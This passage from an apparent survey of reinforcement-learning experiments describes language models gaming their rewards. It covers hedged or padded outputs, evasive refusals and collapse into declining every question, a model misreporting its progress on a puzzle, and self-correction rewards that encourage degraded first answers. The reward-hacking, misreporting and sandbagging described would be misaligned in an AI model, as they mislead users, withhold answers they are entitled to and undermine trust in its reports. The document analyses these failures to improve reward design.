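A commercial search system had a similar problem with length, this time caused by hedging. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites users' queries in a short-video app, using the video each user has just watched to infer what they want. Nobody can say for certain which rewrite is best, so the reward comes from the app's relevance model, which scores how well a query matches a video. A rewrite gets a higher reward if it matches videos people clicked on and a lower one if it matches videos they ignored.

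During a pilot, the rewriter began to add clauses that named several things the user might have meant, which avoided the risk of picking the wrong one. For example, if someone watched a bread recipe and then searched for "starter", a hedged rewrite might be "sourdough starter recipe or how to feed a starter or starter kit".

Two flaws in the reward favoured such queries. First, the relevance model scored queries slightly higher when they shared words with a video. The clicked videos covered a wider range of intents than the ignored ones, so naming more intents raised the scores of clicked videos more. Second, the model read only the first 30 tokens, so running past that point did not lower a query's score.

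The reward kept improving while this happened. The developers noticed because they were also tracking the average length of the rewrites and the share that hit the limit, and both were climbing. They responded by multiplying the reward by two small penalties:

final reward = reward × min(25 / length, 1)^0.05 × 0.98 if the limit cut the query off

Together, the penalties can remove at most about 3% of the reward. Wen and colleagues trained the model twice on the same week of data, once with the penalties and once without. The penalties reduced the average query length from 27.6 tokens to 22.9 and the share of queries that hit the limit from 82% to 38%. They may work despite their size because the training method, a form of preference optimisation, learns from pairs of better and worse rewrites, so a slight change in score can decide which of two similar queries counts as better.

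The score for clicked videos, which hedging was supposed to inflate, rose from 0.374 to 0.394 when the penalties were on. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because if naming several intents were the best way to raise the score, discouraging it should have lowered the score. Perhaps the model had been hedging too much, and the extra clauses were crowding out more useful words. The rise could also be due to chance, since there was only one comparison.

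Wen and colleagues did not count hedges directly. Their penalties are based on length, so they would miss a short query that names two intents and penalize a long query that names one. The test is good evidence that a length penalty shortens queries, but weaker evidence that it reduces hedging.

### Penalising hedges without penalising doubt

Hedging can be checked more directly in image captions, because a grader can compare each hedge with the picture. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a 32-billion-parameter model to write long captions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. The paper first tests a reward in which the judge gives each caption an overall mark out of ten. The captions became shorter and made fewer false claims, but they left out more of what was in the picture. When the judge had no reference caption, the model's average score on a public captioning test fell from 69.5 to 65.8, and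 its score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1.

This is partly because the judge was instructed to penalise false claims more than omissions. Omissions are also harder to spot, so a model risks fairly little by saying less. When Gemini and GPT-5.2 graded the same captions, their counts of false claims correlated at 0.54, but their counts of missing facts correlated at only 0.33. In another check, Gemini found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption with a human-written caption for comparison and 0.44 without one.

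*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the overall mark with a list of differences between the model's caption and a reference caption. The judge checks each difference against the image, and the reward depends on how many errors it finds and how serious they are. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would make short, non-committal captions look perfect.

A model can still avoid errors under this scheme by writing "possibly a dog" or "a dog or a wolf". The judge is told to count this as an error if the picture clearly shows which it is, and to accept it if the picture is unclear. A separate program then searches the caption for hedging phrases and reduces the reward if there are too many:

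final reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × max(0, hedges − free hedges))

A caption can include one hedge without penalty for every full 90 words. A 200-word caption with two hedges keeps its whole reward, and one with five hedges is three over the limit and keeps about 74%. The quota is meant to avoid penalizing natural uncertainty, on the reasoning that a long, detailed description will contain a few doubtful points even if its author is honest.

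This is a sensible idea, but length is a crude measure of how much doubt is justified. A 200-word caption of a blurred photograph might need five hedges to be accurate, and it would lose a quarter of its reward. The quota also gives the model a reason to pad, since another 90 words allow one more hedge without penalty. Beyond the quota, an extra hedge still increases the reward if it raises the rest of the score by more than about 10.5%. The list of phrases includes "about" and "around", which often don't express doubt, as in "a fence around the garden". *ClaimDiff-RL* describes a filter for harmless uses of "or", but not for these.

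The instruction to the judge comes closer to separating honest uncertainty from evasion because it has the judge compare the hedge with the evidence, but the result is only as reliable as the judge. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's decisions on false claims and missing facts and agreed with 87% of them. This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly test Gemini's decisions on hedges.

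There is less evidence on the penalty itself. *ClaimDiff-RL* sets its strength at 0.1 without separate tuning, and the main results do not isolate its effect, although an appendix compares results with and without it. Another experiment omits the penalty and varies how much extra weight serious errors receive. With equal weights, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. With the heaviest weighting, false claims fell to 1.32 and missing facts rose to 0.92. Penalizing false claims more heavily therefore led the model to leave more out, even without hedging.

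### Refusing to be safe

Over-refusal can arise in the same way when the reward favours caution. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists over-cautious replies among the ways a model can exploit a reward model trained on human preferences. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better reply. Later, the model exploits the reward model's mistakes, and its replies can become repetitive or needlessly cautious.

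Miao and colleagues detect hacked replies by looking for outliers in their reward model's internal representations. They flag a reply if its representation is very unlikely to belong with those of replies from before reinforcement learning. This may catch a model that has drifted into refusing everything. But the method doesn't show whether the caution was justified, and a model that had learned to admit its limits more often might look unusual too.

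The incentive to refuse is easier to see in a handwritten reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, some of which were risky and called for a refusal. They made their simplest reward lopsided on purpose to see what the models would do. It gave the following scores.

| Request | Score for refusing | Score for answering |
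|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The scoring in the last row rewards the wrong behaviour. Refusing an ambiguous request earned 1.5 points more than answering it, even though the reference reply was a helpful answer with a short safety note.

The first two rows also favour refusal, though less obviously. If a model estimates a probability *q* that a request is risky, refusing has the higher expected score whenever *q* is above one third. This is the same threshold rule, with the chance of risk replacing the chance of being wrong. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 36% were risky, so a model that couldn't tell which requests were risky would score higher by refusing everything than by answering everything. The reward also subtracted 0.01 for every word, which lowers the threshold from 33% to about 23% when the choice is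 between a 100-word answer and a 10-word refusal.

Adding ambiguous requests made the incentive to refuse much stronger. With Yao and colleagues' mix of requests, and ignoring the length penalty, refusing everything would earn an average of 0.72 points per request, while answering everything would earn about zero. A model that judged every request correctly could still earn more by answering the benign ones.

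After training, a much larger model judged whether each reply was reward hacking. Its criteria included unnecessary refusals, stock apologies and generic answers, but not justified refusals of risky requests. When the data included ambiguous requests, the share of replies classed as hacking rose from 42.6% to 48.1% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 33.2% to 39.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model. These are not refusal rates, but refusals also became more common with ambiguous requests, especially under this reward.

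Larger models hacked less, and the 32-billion-parameter model's hacking rate was 18.3% without ambiguous requests. Even so, the judge preferred the version from before reinforcement learning on 54.9% of requests. The judge was from the same Qwen family as the models it graded, and Yao and colleagues note that its biases may affect the results.

A second reward changed the score for refusing an ambiguous request to −0.2 and added up to 3 points for using the same words as the reference reply. In runs without ambiguous requests, hacking fell from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the largest. The corrected score can't explain this drop because it never applied in those runs. The scores for benign and risky requests also changed, but on those scores alone, refusing still scored higher once the risk passed about 36%. Most of the improvement therefore probably came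 from the word matching, which adds few points for a stock apology when the reference is a helpful answer.

Checking more of the reply did not always reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues added points for mentioning objects in the image, scored by a simple word match, the hacking rate rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points at every model size. A model could earn these points by naming objects without showing that it had understood the image.

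The training method also affected how often models hacked the reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact apology, 1 point for similar wording and −1 for everything else. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. They suggest that GRPO's division weakened the effect of the extreme reward. This step may therefore limit the damage from a very large reward, even though it can also magnify a tiny reward for declining.

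## Training experiments that put a price on abstention

When researchers set a reward for saying "I don't know", training often teaches the model to decline questions it can't answer and keep trying the ones it could get right. But a small change to the reward, the answer checker or the starting model can produce a model that declines everything.

### The same reward for every question

The simplest designs give the same reward for declining any question. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on factual questions in *TruthRL*, and Mohamadi and colleagues tested it on logic puzzles and maths. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* used maths and multiple-choice questions on medicine. All three gave a reward of 1 for a right answer but scored errors and refusals differently. The threshold formula makes these schemes comparable by giving,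 for each, the chance of being right above which answering earns a higher expected reward than declining.

| Experiment | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | −1 | −0.5, 0 or 0.5 | 25%, 50% or 75% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 0 to −20 | 0 | 0% to 95% |
| *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* | −1 | −0.95 to 0.3 | 2.5% to 65% |

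The moderate abstention rewards in the last row, from about −0.25 to 0.3, set thresholds of 37.5% to 65%. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that the highest reward is equivalent to a penalty of only 1.86 for a wrong answer, with no reward or penalty for declining, so the penalties they test are much stricter.

Wei and colleagues trained several models with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a test of factual knowledge. The next table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which received retrieved documents with each question. Another language model judged the answers.

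| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Comparing neighbouring rows shows roughly which questions each increase in the reward led the model to decline. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, refusals rose by 8.6 points, while right answers fell by only 1.1 points and wrong ones by 7.5. The model would therefore have got about 13% of the newly declined questions right, so most of these refusals were honest.

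Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 added another 9.7 percentage points of refusals. About 63% of these added refusals (6.1 points) replaced right answers, which makes many of them evasive. But they follow from the designer's choice of reward, because at 0.5 the model scores higher on average by declining any question it has less than a 75% chance of getting right. These estimates are approximate because they compare separate training runs.

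Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining. They compare models by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which equals the average reward when declining earns 0. The model trained with that reward was therefore trained to maximise the score used to judge it, and a user who minds errors more might prefer a different reward for declining.

The model trained with a reward of 0 also adjusted its caution to the subject. It declined 84.5% of the time on CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, but only 2.7% of the time on grade-school maths, which was not in its training data. It got 84.6% of the maths questions right, slightly more than before training.

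Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a wider range of penalties. Their puzzles describe five to seven people who either always tell the truth or always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a version of GRPO that omits division by the standard deviation. With no penalty for errors, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and almost never declined to answer. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

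They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition maths.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | Near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one point. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 points of errors but also about 25 points of right answers. The model would have solved roughly 88% of the extra problems it declined, just below the 91% threshold for answering. Training produced more or less the behavior the reward favored, so objections to these refusals apply to the choice of penalty.

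A developer might prefer one model that adjusts its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the maths problems, the refusal rate varied by only 8 points across penalties from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points across separately trained models. They suggest that training treats the changing penalty partly as noise. Stated confidence targets produced a change of about 30 points in the work of He and colleagues, so the weak response may have more to do with the reward's scale than with stating the penalty in the prompt.

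A retry experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues makes it harder to separate honest refusals from evasive ones. They took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it declined, up to 64 attempts in total. Refusals fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So when the model eventually answered a puzzle it had first declined, it was right about 79% of the time.

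That looks like a model refusing puzzles it can do, but the model may be declining only when its reasoning before the reply has gone badly. Each refusal would then be honest about that attempt, even though the model has a good chance of solving the puzzle on another try. A grader who wants to penalise evasive refusals has to decide whether to judge them by the attempt the model made or by its chance of solving the puzzle over many attempts.

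### Refusal collapse

The clearest example of a model that learned to decline everything comes from *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each question required facts from several articles, such as a question about where a particular film's director was born. The prompt allowed the model to reply "not enough information". The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount for declining.

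Some runs started from the model as released, and others from a version fine-tuned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model. The table gives averages over three question sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue.

| Reward for declining | Right, no fine-tuning | Declined, no fine-tuning | Right, fine-tuned | Declined, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
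| 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 99.9% | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.4 | – | – | 46.9% | 33.8% |
| 0.6 | – | – | 43.8% | 42.1% |
| 0.8 | – | – | 42.6% | 44.1% |

Without fine-tuning, raising the reward for declining from 0 to 0.05 took the model from answering almost everything to declining almost everything. With a reward of 0.05, declining should be the better choice only on questions the model has less than a 5% chance of getting right, yet the same model learned to get about half the questions right when declining earned no reward. The most likely explanation is GRPO's normalisation, which can give a tiny reward the same weight as a large one. The agents were also rewarded for citing the documents that contain the answer, but a refusal can include citations too, and this reward did not prevent the collapse.

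The fine-tuned model avoided collapse even at a reward of 0.8, though its share of right answers fell by 12.6 points. It may have avoided collapse because it got more questions right from the start, so training more often compared refusals with successful attempts at the same question. Or it may have done so because training had few refusals to reinforce, since the model declined none of the test questions after imitating the successful searches. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

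The starting model mattered just as much when Zhang and colleagues kept the reward for declining at 0 and added unanswerable questions. When these made up 30% of the training data, the model without fine-tuning declined 52.2% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. The fine-tuned model declined only 1.8%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 54.4% to 55.7%. Zhang and colleagues interpret its low rate of declining as overconfidence, but it may also be the right behaviour, since the test questions have answers and the model's accuracy improved.

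Other collapses resulted from a harsh penalty for errors. In the grade-school maths experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, the model trained with a penalty of about 9 declined every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts, and those problems don't fit any plausible reading of "unlikely to succeed".

In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the model trained with a penalty of 20 for errors collapsed into abstention, although the reward did not favour abstaining. Declining every puzzle scores 0, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 per puzzle when they rescored it with a penalty of 20. The collapsed model could therefore have earned much more by answering the easier puzzles.

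The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed too. At about step 80, it was declining 97% of the easier puzzles. By step 300, this had fallen to 10%, while it still declined more than 95% of the harder ones. A developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have concluded that the model had collapsed. It probably recovered because it still attempted a few easy puzzles, which gave training some right answers to reinforce.

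A faulty answer checker can lead a model to abstain on almost every question, even if the rewards are moderate. Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a simple rule-based checker and kept the rewards at 1, 0 and −1. The model then declined about 96% of questions and got none right. They attribute the difference to the judge's better handling of partly correct answers and subtle errors.

Before training, about 53% of Llama's answers were right, just above the 50% threshold. If a checker rejects 6% of the right answers because of their wording, the apparent success rate falls below 50%, and answering loses points on average. Declining is then a sensible response, but only because the checker understates the model's ability.

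The thresholds in these collapsed runs range from 5% to 95%, so a designer can't prevent collapse just by choosing a moderate threshold. Tracking the refusal rate during training would have revealed every case. Tracking it on questions the original model reliably solved is more useful, because a rise there can't come from honest abstention.

### A separate reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called AWA-RL (abstention-aware reinforcement learning), pays more for declining questions that the model usually gets wrong. It has three steps.

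1. Before training with abstention rewards, a version of the model that does not decline attempts each training question several times. Its success rate is *p*, with a minimum of 5%.
2. The base reward for declining the question is 1 − p^γ. The designer chooses γ, the "courage" factor, between 0 and 1. A lower γ gives a smaller reward for declining.
3. During training, the program compares the share of replies that decline with an expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ over the questions in the batch. It lowers the reward if the model declines more often than expected and raises it if the model declines less often.

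Zhang and colleagues got their best overall results with γ = 0.2. The following table shows the base rewards for that value, before the adjustment in the third step.

| Success rate (p) | Base reward for declining | Average reward for answering | Best-paid reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 | Decline |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.10 | Decline |
| 24.5% | 0.245 | 0.245 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.13 | 0.50 | Answer |
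| 80% | 0.04 | 0.80 | Answer |

A right answer earns 1 however the designer transforms the success rate *p*, so answering earns *p* on average. It therefore earns a higher average reward than declining when *p* is above about 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues incorrectly treat *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering and compare that with the reward for declining. On their account, answering is better whenever *p*^γ is above 0.5. With γ = 0.2, the model should then never decline, because even the minimum success rate of 5% gives 0.55.

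The adjustment in the third step lowers the reward for declining to −1 if every reply declines, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. If no reply declines, the reward rises to 1, the same as for a right answer. Between these extremes, it changes in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected shares, after some smoothing to limit the effect of chance variation. The adjustment probably does much to prevent collapse, and it also encourages refusals in a model that rarely declines. The published comparisons vary γ but never switch the adjustment off, so they do not show how much each step contributes.

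The adjustment also creates something like a quota for refusals. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each question in a batch. With γ = 0.2, it should attempt them all, but the expected share of refusals is 13%. If the model declines nothing, the reward for declining rises to 1, twice the average reward for an attempt. Declining would continue to earn more than attempting until about 7% of replies were refusals, so the reward would cause evasive refusals.

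The results are nevertheless better than those of fixed rewards. The table compares fine-tuned models with similar break-even points.

| Reward for declining | Break-even success rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 24.5% | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 40% | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
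| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, precision (the share of attempted answers that were right) rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%. The fixed reward of 0.2 led to nearly the same number of errors but lowered accuracy by another four points. AWA-RL's refusals were better targeted, since about 13% of its extra refusals fell on questions the model would otherwise have got right, compared with about 28% for the fixed reward. The advantage was smaller at more cautious settings, where AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 got 1.5 points more right than the fixed reward of 0.4 but also 1.7 points more wrong.

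AWA-RL also avoided collapse without fine-tuning. At γ = 0.2, the model trained this way declined 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, compared with 49.3% for the model that received no reward for declining.

The averages hide large differences between the three question sets, as the figures for the fine-tuned models show.

| Question set | Right, no reward for declining | Right, γ = 0.2 | Wrong, γ = 0.2 | Declined, γ = 0.2 |
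|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.4% | 68.4% | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% | 50.8% | 15.1% | 34.1% |
| MuSiQue | 39.2% | 39.5% | 46.8% | 13.7% |

All of the lost accuracy comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA, which was not in the reinforcement learning data, the model declined almost a tenth of the questions and still got slightly more right. This suggests that the behaviour carries over to new questions.

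MuSiQue is the hardest set by far, yet the model refused its questions much less often than those in 2WikiMultiHopQA and got nearly half of them wrong. If refusals tracked ability, the model would have refused more often on MuSiQue. Perhaps missing facts are easier to notice in 2WikiMultiHopQA, while a failed search on MuSiQue turns up something that looks like an answer. Models trained only to imitate a mixture of answers and refusals had the same bias, so AWA-RL did not create it. But a reward that adjusts to each question during training evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse new questions it can't answer.

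### Models that rarely decline

A reward for declining has no effect if the model never declines. *Knowing When to Quit* studies this problem with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines a list of numbers to reach a target. In a preliminary test of five models, including Qwen3-235B, almost none gave up, however hard the puzzle was, unless the prompt encouraged it.

The proposed remedy turns failed attempts into examples of refusal. When an attempt ends in a wrong answer, the training program keeps the reasoning but removes the answer. It inserts a sentence such as "Sorry, I cannot solve this problem" and has the model summarise how far it got. The program then adds the edited attempt to the training batch with a reward of 0, alongside the original failure, which gets −1.

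Adding a refusal for each failed attempt could teach a model to give up on easy puzzles, because even a good solver sometimes fails. GRPO prevents this by comparing each reward with the group's mean. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the program adds 12 refusals to the 12 failures, and the mean reward is (4 − 12) / 28, or about −0.29. Refusals score 0, which is above the mean, so they become more likely. If 12 attempts succeed, the program adds 4 refusals to the 4 failures, the mean is 0.4, and refusals become less likely. The threshold is still a 50% success rate, as it was without the added refusals.

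The table shows results on Countdown for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Training | Right, 8B | Declined, 8B | Right, 14B | Declined, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 63.3% | 7.9% |
| 0 for declining | 62.7% | 0.5% | 68.2% | 24.6% |
| 0.5 for declining | 63.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Inserted refusals | 61.0% | 37.2% | 67.3% | 32.5% |

Inserted refusals nearly eliminated wrong answers in both models and lowered accuracy by at most a few points. The outcome clearly depends on more than the reward, because the reward alone failed for the smaller model even when declining earned 0.5, ten times the reward that made Zhang and colleagues' agent decline everything.

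*Knowing When to Quit* attributes the failure to a lack of refusals among the model's own attempts. This explanation can't be complete, because the untrained 8-billion-parameter model declined 13.9% of puzzles in the main test. If the training prompts were similar, there were refusals to reinforce, and training nearly eliminated them. On many puzzles, enough attempts may have succeeded that declining scored poorly by comparison, and the model may then have learned to avoid declining even on puzzles it had no chance of solving.

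Fine-tuning a model on examples of good refusals generalised badly. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate correct solutions and valid refusals did well on Countdown, but on Sudoku it declined 95% of the puzzles and solved none, although the original model solved 47%. Wei and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained to answer "I don't know" to factual questions it had failed 256 times. It declined 91% of grade-school maths problems, although the original model got 83% right. Both models seem to have learned to decline unfamiliar questions in general.

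With inserted refusals, the 8-billion-parameter model still solved 46% of the Sudoku puzzles, and the share of its failures that it presented as answers fell from 89% to 43%. The 14-billion-parameter model's solve rate fell more, from 51% to 45%.

An admission of failure can still be misleading. In one published example, the given numbers can be combined to reach the target of 151, but the model gives up and reports that its closest attempt "nearly reached the target", when its best result was 89. The scoring program checks only for a phrase that signals refusal, so this reply earned the same reward as an accurate one would have. Rewards based on a model's stated reason for giving up are meant to prevent this.

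### Stale estimates, lost practice and small models

AWA-RL estimates the model's ability only once, before training, although training is supposed to improve it. For a question with an initial success rate of 10%, declining earns a base reward of 0.37 at γ = 0.2. If the model's success rate rises to 30%, answering still earns less than declining. With an updated estimate, declining would earn only 0.21, which is less than answering would earn. The batch-wide adjustment doesn't correct this because it doesn't account for which questions have become easier. Re-estimating ability frequently would help, but it takes more computation.

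Wei and colleagues marked each question as beyond the model's knowledge if the model failed it 256 times before training. They then gave 1 for declining such a question and −1 for any other reply. Adding this to their usual reward reduced the margin of right over wrong answers on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7 points. The cause may be, as they argue, that these estimates of the model's knowledge stayed fixed during training. The reward also has a more direct flaw, since a model that learns the answer to a marked question loses a point for giving it.

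Zhang and colleagues' results without fine-tuning suggest that rewarding refusals can also stop a model from learning things it could have learned. With γ = 1, the setting that rewarded refusals most, the model declined 36% of questions and got 47.5% of the rest right. A model that received no reward for declining answered almost everything and got 50.0% right. Accuracy should rise when a model declines the questions it is weakest on, so the model trained with γ = 1 had apparently become worse at searching. Fine-tuned models did not have this problem, so it seems safer to teach a skill before rewarding abstention.

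Zhang and colleagues removed questions that the model always or never solved in a preliminary test, because under GRPO the model learns nothing when all its answers to a question earn the same reward. This saves computation but also removes the questions on which honest abstention is most clearly right. They also warn that a model tends to know less about minority cultures and less widely spoken languages, so a reward tied to its ability may lead it to decline questions involving them more often.

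Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and every collapsed model described here had 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence from larger models, having repeated their training on them with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. On CRAG, a 32-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 27.1% to 18.2%, and its right answers rose from about 56% to 58%. A 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, while its right answers barely changed, at about 58%. The 8-billion-parameter model benefited more, mainly because it made more errors to begin with.

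These runs used a moderate threshold and a good judge, so they do not test whether a larger model would collapse under the conditions that made smaller ones collapse. A stronger model should do better because it produces more right answers for training to reinforce. In *Knowing When to Quit*, the 14-billion-parameter model learned from a reward that the smaller one could not use. But developers also train stronger models on harder questions, and if most attempts at those fail, a large model has the same incentive to abstain.

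## Training experiments on self-correction: real fixes, cosmetic revisions and degraded first answers

Trainers can let a model answer a question twice and reward it for being right the second time. The model may learn to fix its mistakes, but it may also learn to make cosmetic revisions or give worse first answers.

### Why a second attempt can end up as a copy

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Gemini 1.5 Flash's second attempts at competition problems from the MATH dataset. After each solution, they told the model that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error. They used the same prompt for right and wrong solutions and gave the model no other feedback.

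In one published exchange, a model trained with their method made a real fix. It had to find the remainder when a product is divided by 7. It multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, and got 24, which led to the right answer.

The untrained model's accuracy on 500 test problems fell from 52.6% on its first attempt to 41.4% after the follow-up prompt, because it changed many right answers to wrong ones.

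Kumar and colleagues also measured how cautious their models became about revising after they were trained to imitate worked corrections. They counted the edits needed to turn the first solution into the second and divided by the combined length of both. The original model sometimes rewrote a solution heavily, while the trained models often made no edits. One trained model, whose examples included some where both attempts were right, scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

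Edit distance detects copies better than it detects cosmetic revisions. A model can rephrase every sentence and keep the wrong answer, while a real fix may change a single digit. Checking whether the final answer changes, and whether it improves, is more informative.

Reinforcement learning alone did not solve the problem. When only the second attempt earned a reward, accuracy rose on both attempts but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon changed its answers much less often. Kumar and colleagues explain that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct its mistakes or by learning to answer well at once and then change nothing. Only the ability to correct mistakes helps when the model gets a new problem wrong.

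A model can also appear to get better at self-correction by copying its first answer. The untrained model's score drops by 11.2 points between attempts, while the score of a model that always repeats its first answer stays the same. An improvement of up to 11.2 points over the untrained model could therefore come from a model that has stopped revising.

### Training in two stages

SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues developed in response, has two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first attempts close to the original model's. The model can't earn much by improving its first answer, so it has to improve between attempts. In the second stage, each attempt earns 1 point if it is right, and the second also earns a bonus of 10 times the change in correctness from the first. A much weaker KL penalty applies to both attempts.

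The table shows the results on the 500 maths problems. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Original model | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first attempt | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Right on the second attempt | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong then right, share of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right then wrong, share of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Share of wrong first answers fixed | 9.7% | 14.5% |
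| Share of right first answers spoiled | 30.0% | 2.3% |

SCoRe training raised the change in score between attempts from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 of those points, and fixing more wrong ones for only 1.2. The trained model fixed 29 problems and the original model 23, although the trained model had fewer mistakes left to fix. On maths, SCoRe therefore mainly taught the model when to leave a right answer alone, which is useful but a smaller achievement than the headline figure suggests.

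The results for code contain more real fixes. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, the model fixed about 32% of its wrong first programs, up from about 17%, and its accuracy gain from the first attempt to the second rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on maths.

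| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the correction bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |

Both the first stage and the bonus seem to help, though the bonus accounts for only nine extra right answers out of 500. In the most demanding comparison, SCoRe's second attempts scored 2.6 points higher than the first attempts of the model trained to answer once, so the second attempt adds something that ordinary training didn't.

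A test with more computation supports this. When Kumar and colleagues sampled 32 independent solutions per problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. When they used half of the 32 samples for corrections instead, it rose by 10.5 points.

### When a correction bonus favours a worse first answer

The bonus creates a new way to earn reward without improving. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the size of the bonus, the two attempts together earn

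total = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward | With α = 1 | With α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 2 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If α is above 1, a repaired answer earns more reward than one that was right from the start. If training also adjusts the first attempt according to the total reward, a model that could have solved the problem at once would earn more by degrading its first answer and then correcting it.

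A model could score higher by starting with a wrong answer even if it usually failed to correct it. After SCoRe, the model changed 2.3% of its correct first answers to wrong ones, so starting with a correct answer would score about 1.74 points on average at α = 10. Starting with a wrong answer would score higher if the model corrected it at least 16% of the time. The model already corrected 14.5% of its ordinary mistakes, and a mistake on a problem it can solve should be far easier to correct.

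SCoRe removes this incentive by training each attempt on its own reward. A right first answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, whatever the second answer is. The bonus affects only the second attempt, where it raises the difference between a right and a wrong answer from 1 point to 11.

Kumar and colleagues also tried passing 80% of the second attempt's reward back to the first, with α = 1. The model stopped correcting itself, much as it had without a bonus. This setting could not have encouraged degraded first answers, because an answer that was correct from the start earned 1.8 points, while one corrected on the second attempt earned only 1.6. With α = 10, the corrected answer would have earned 8.8.

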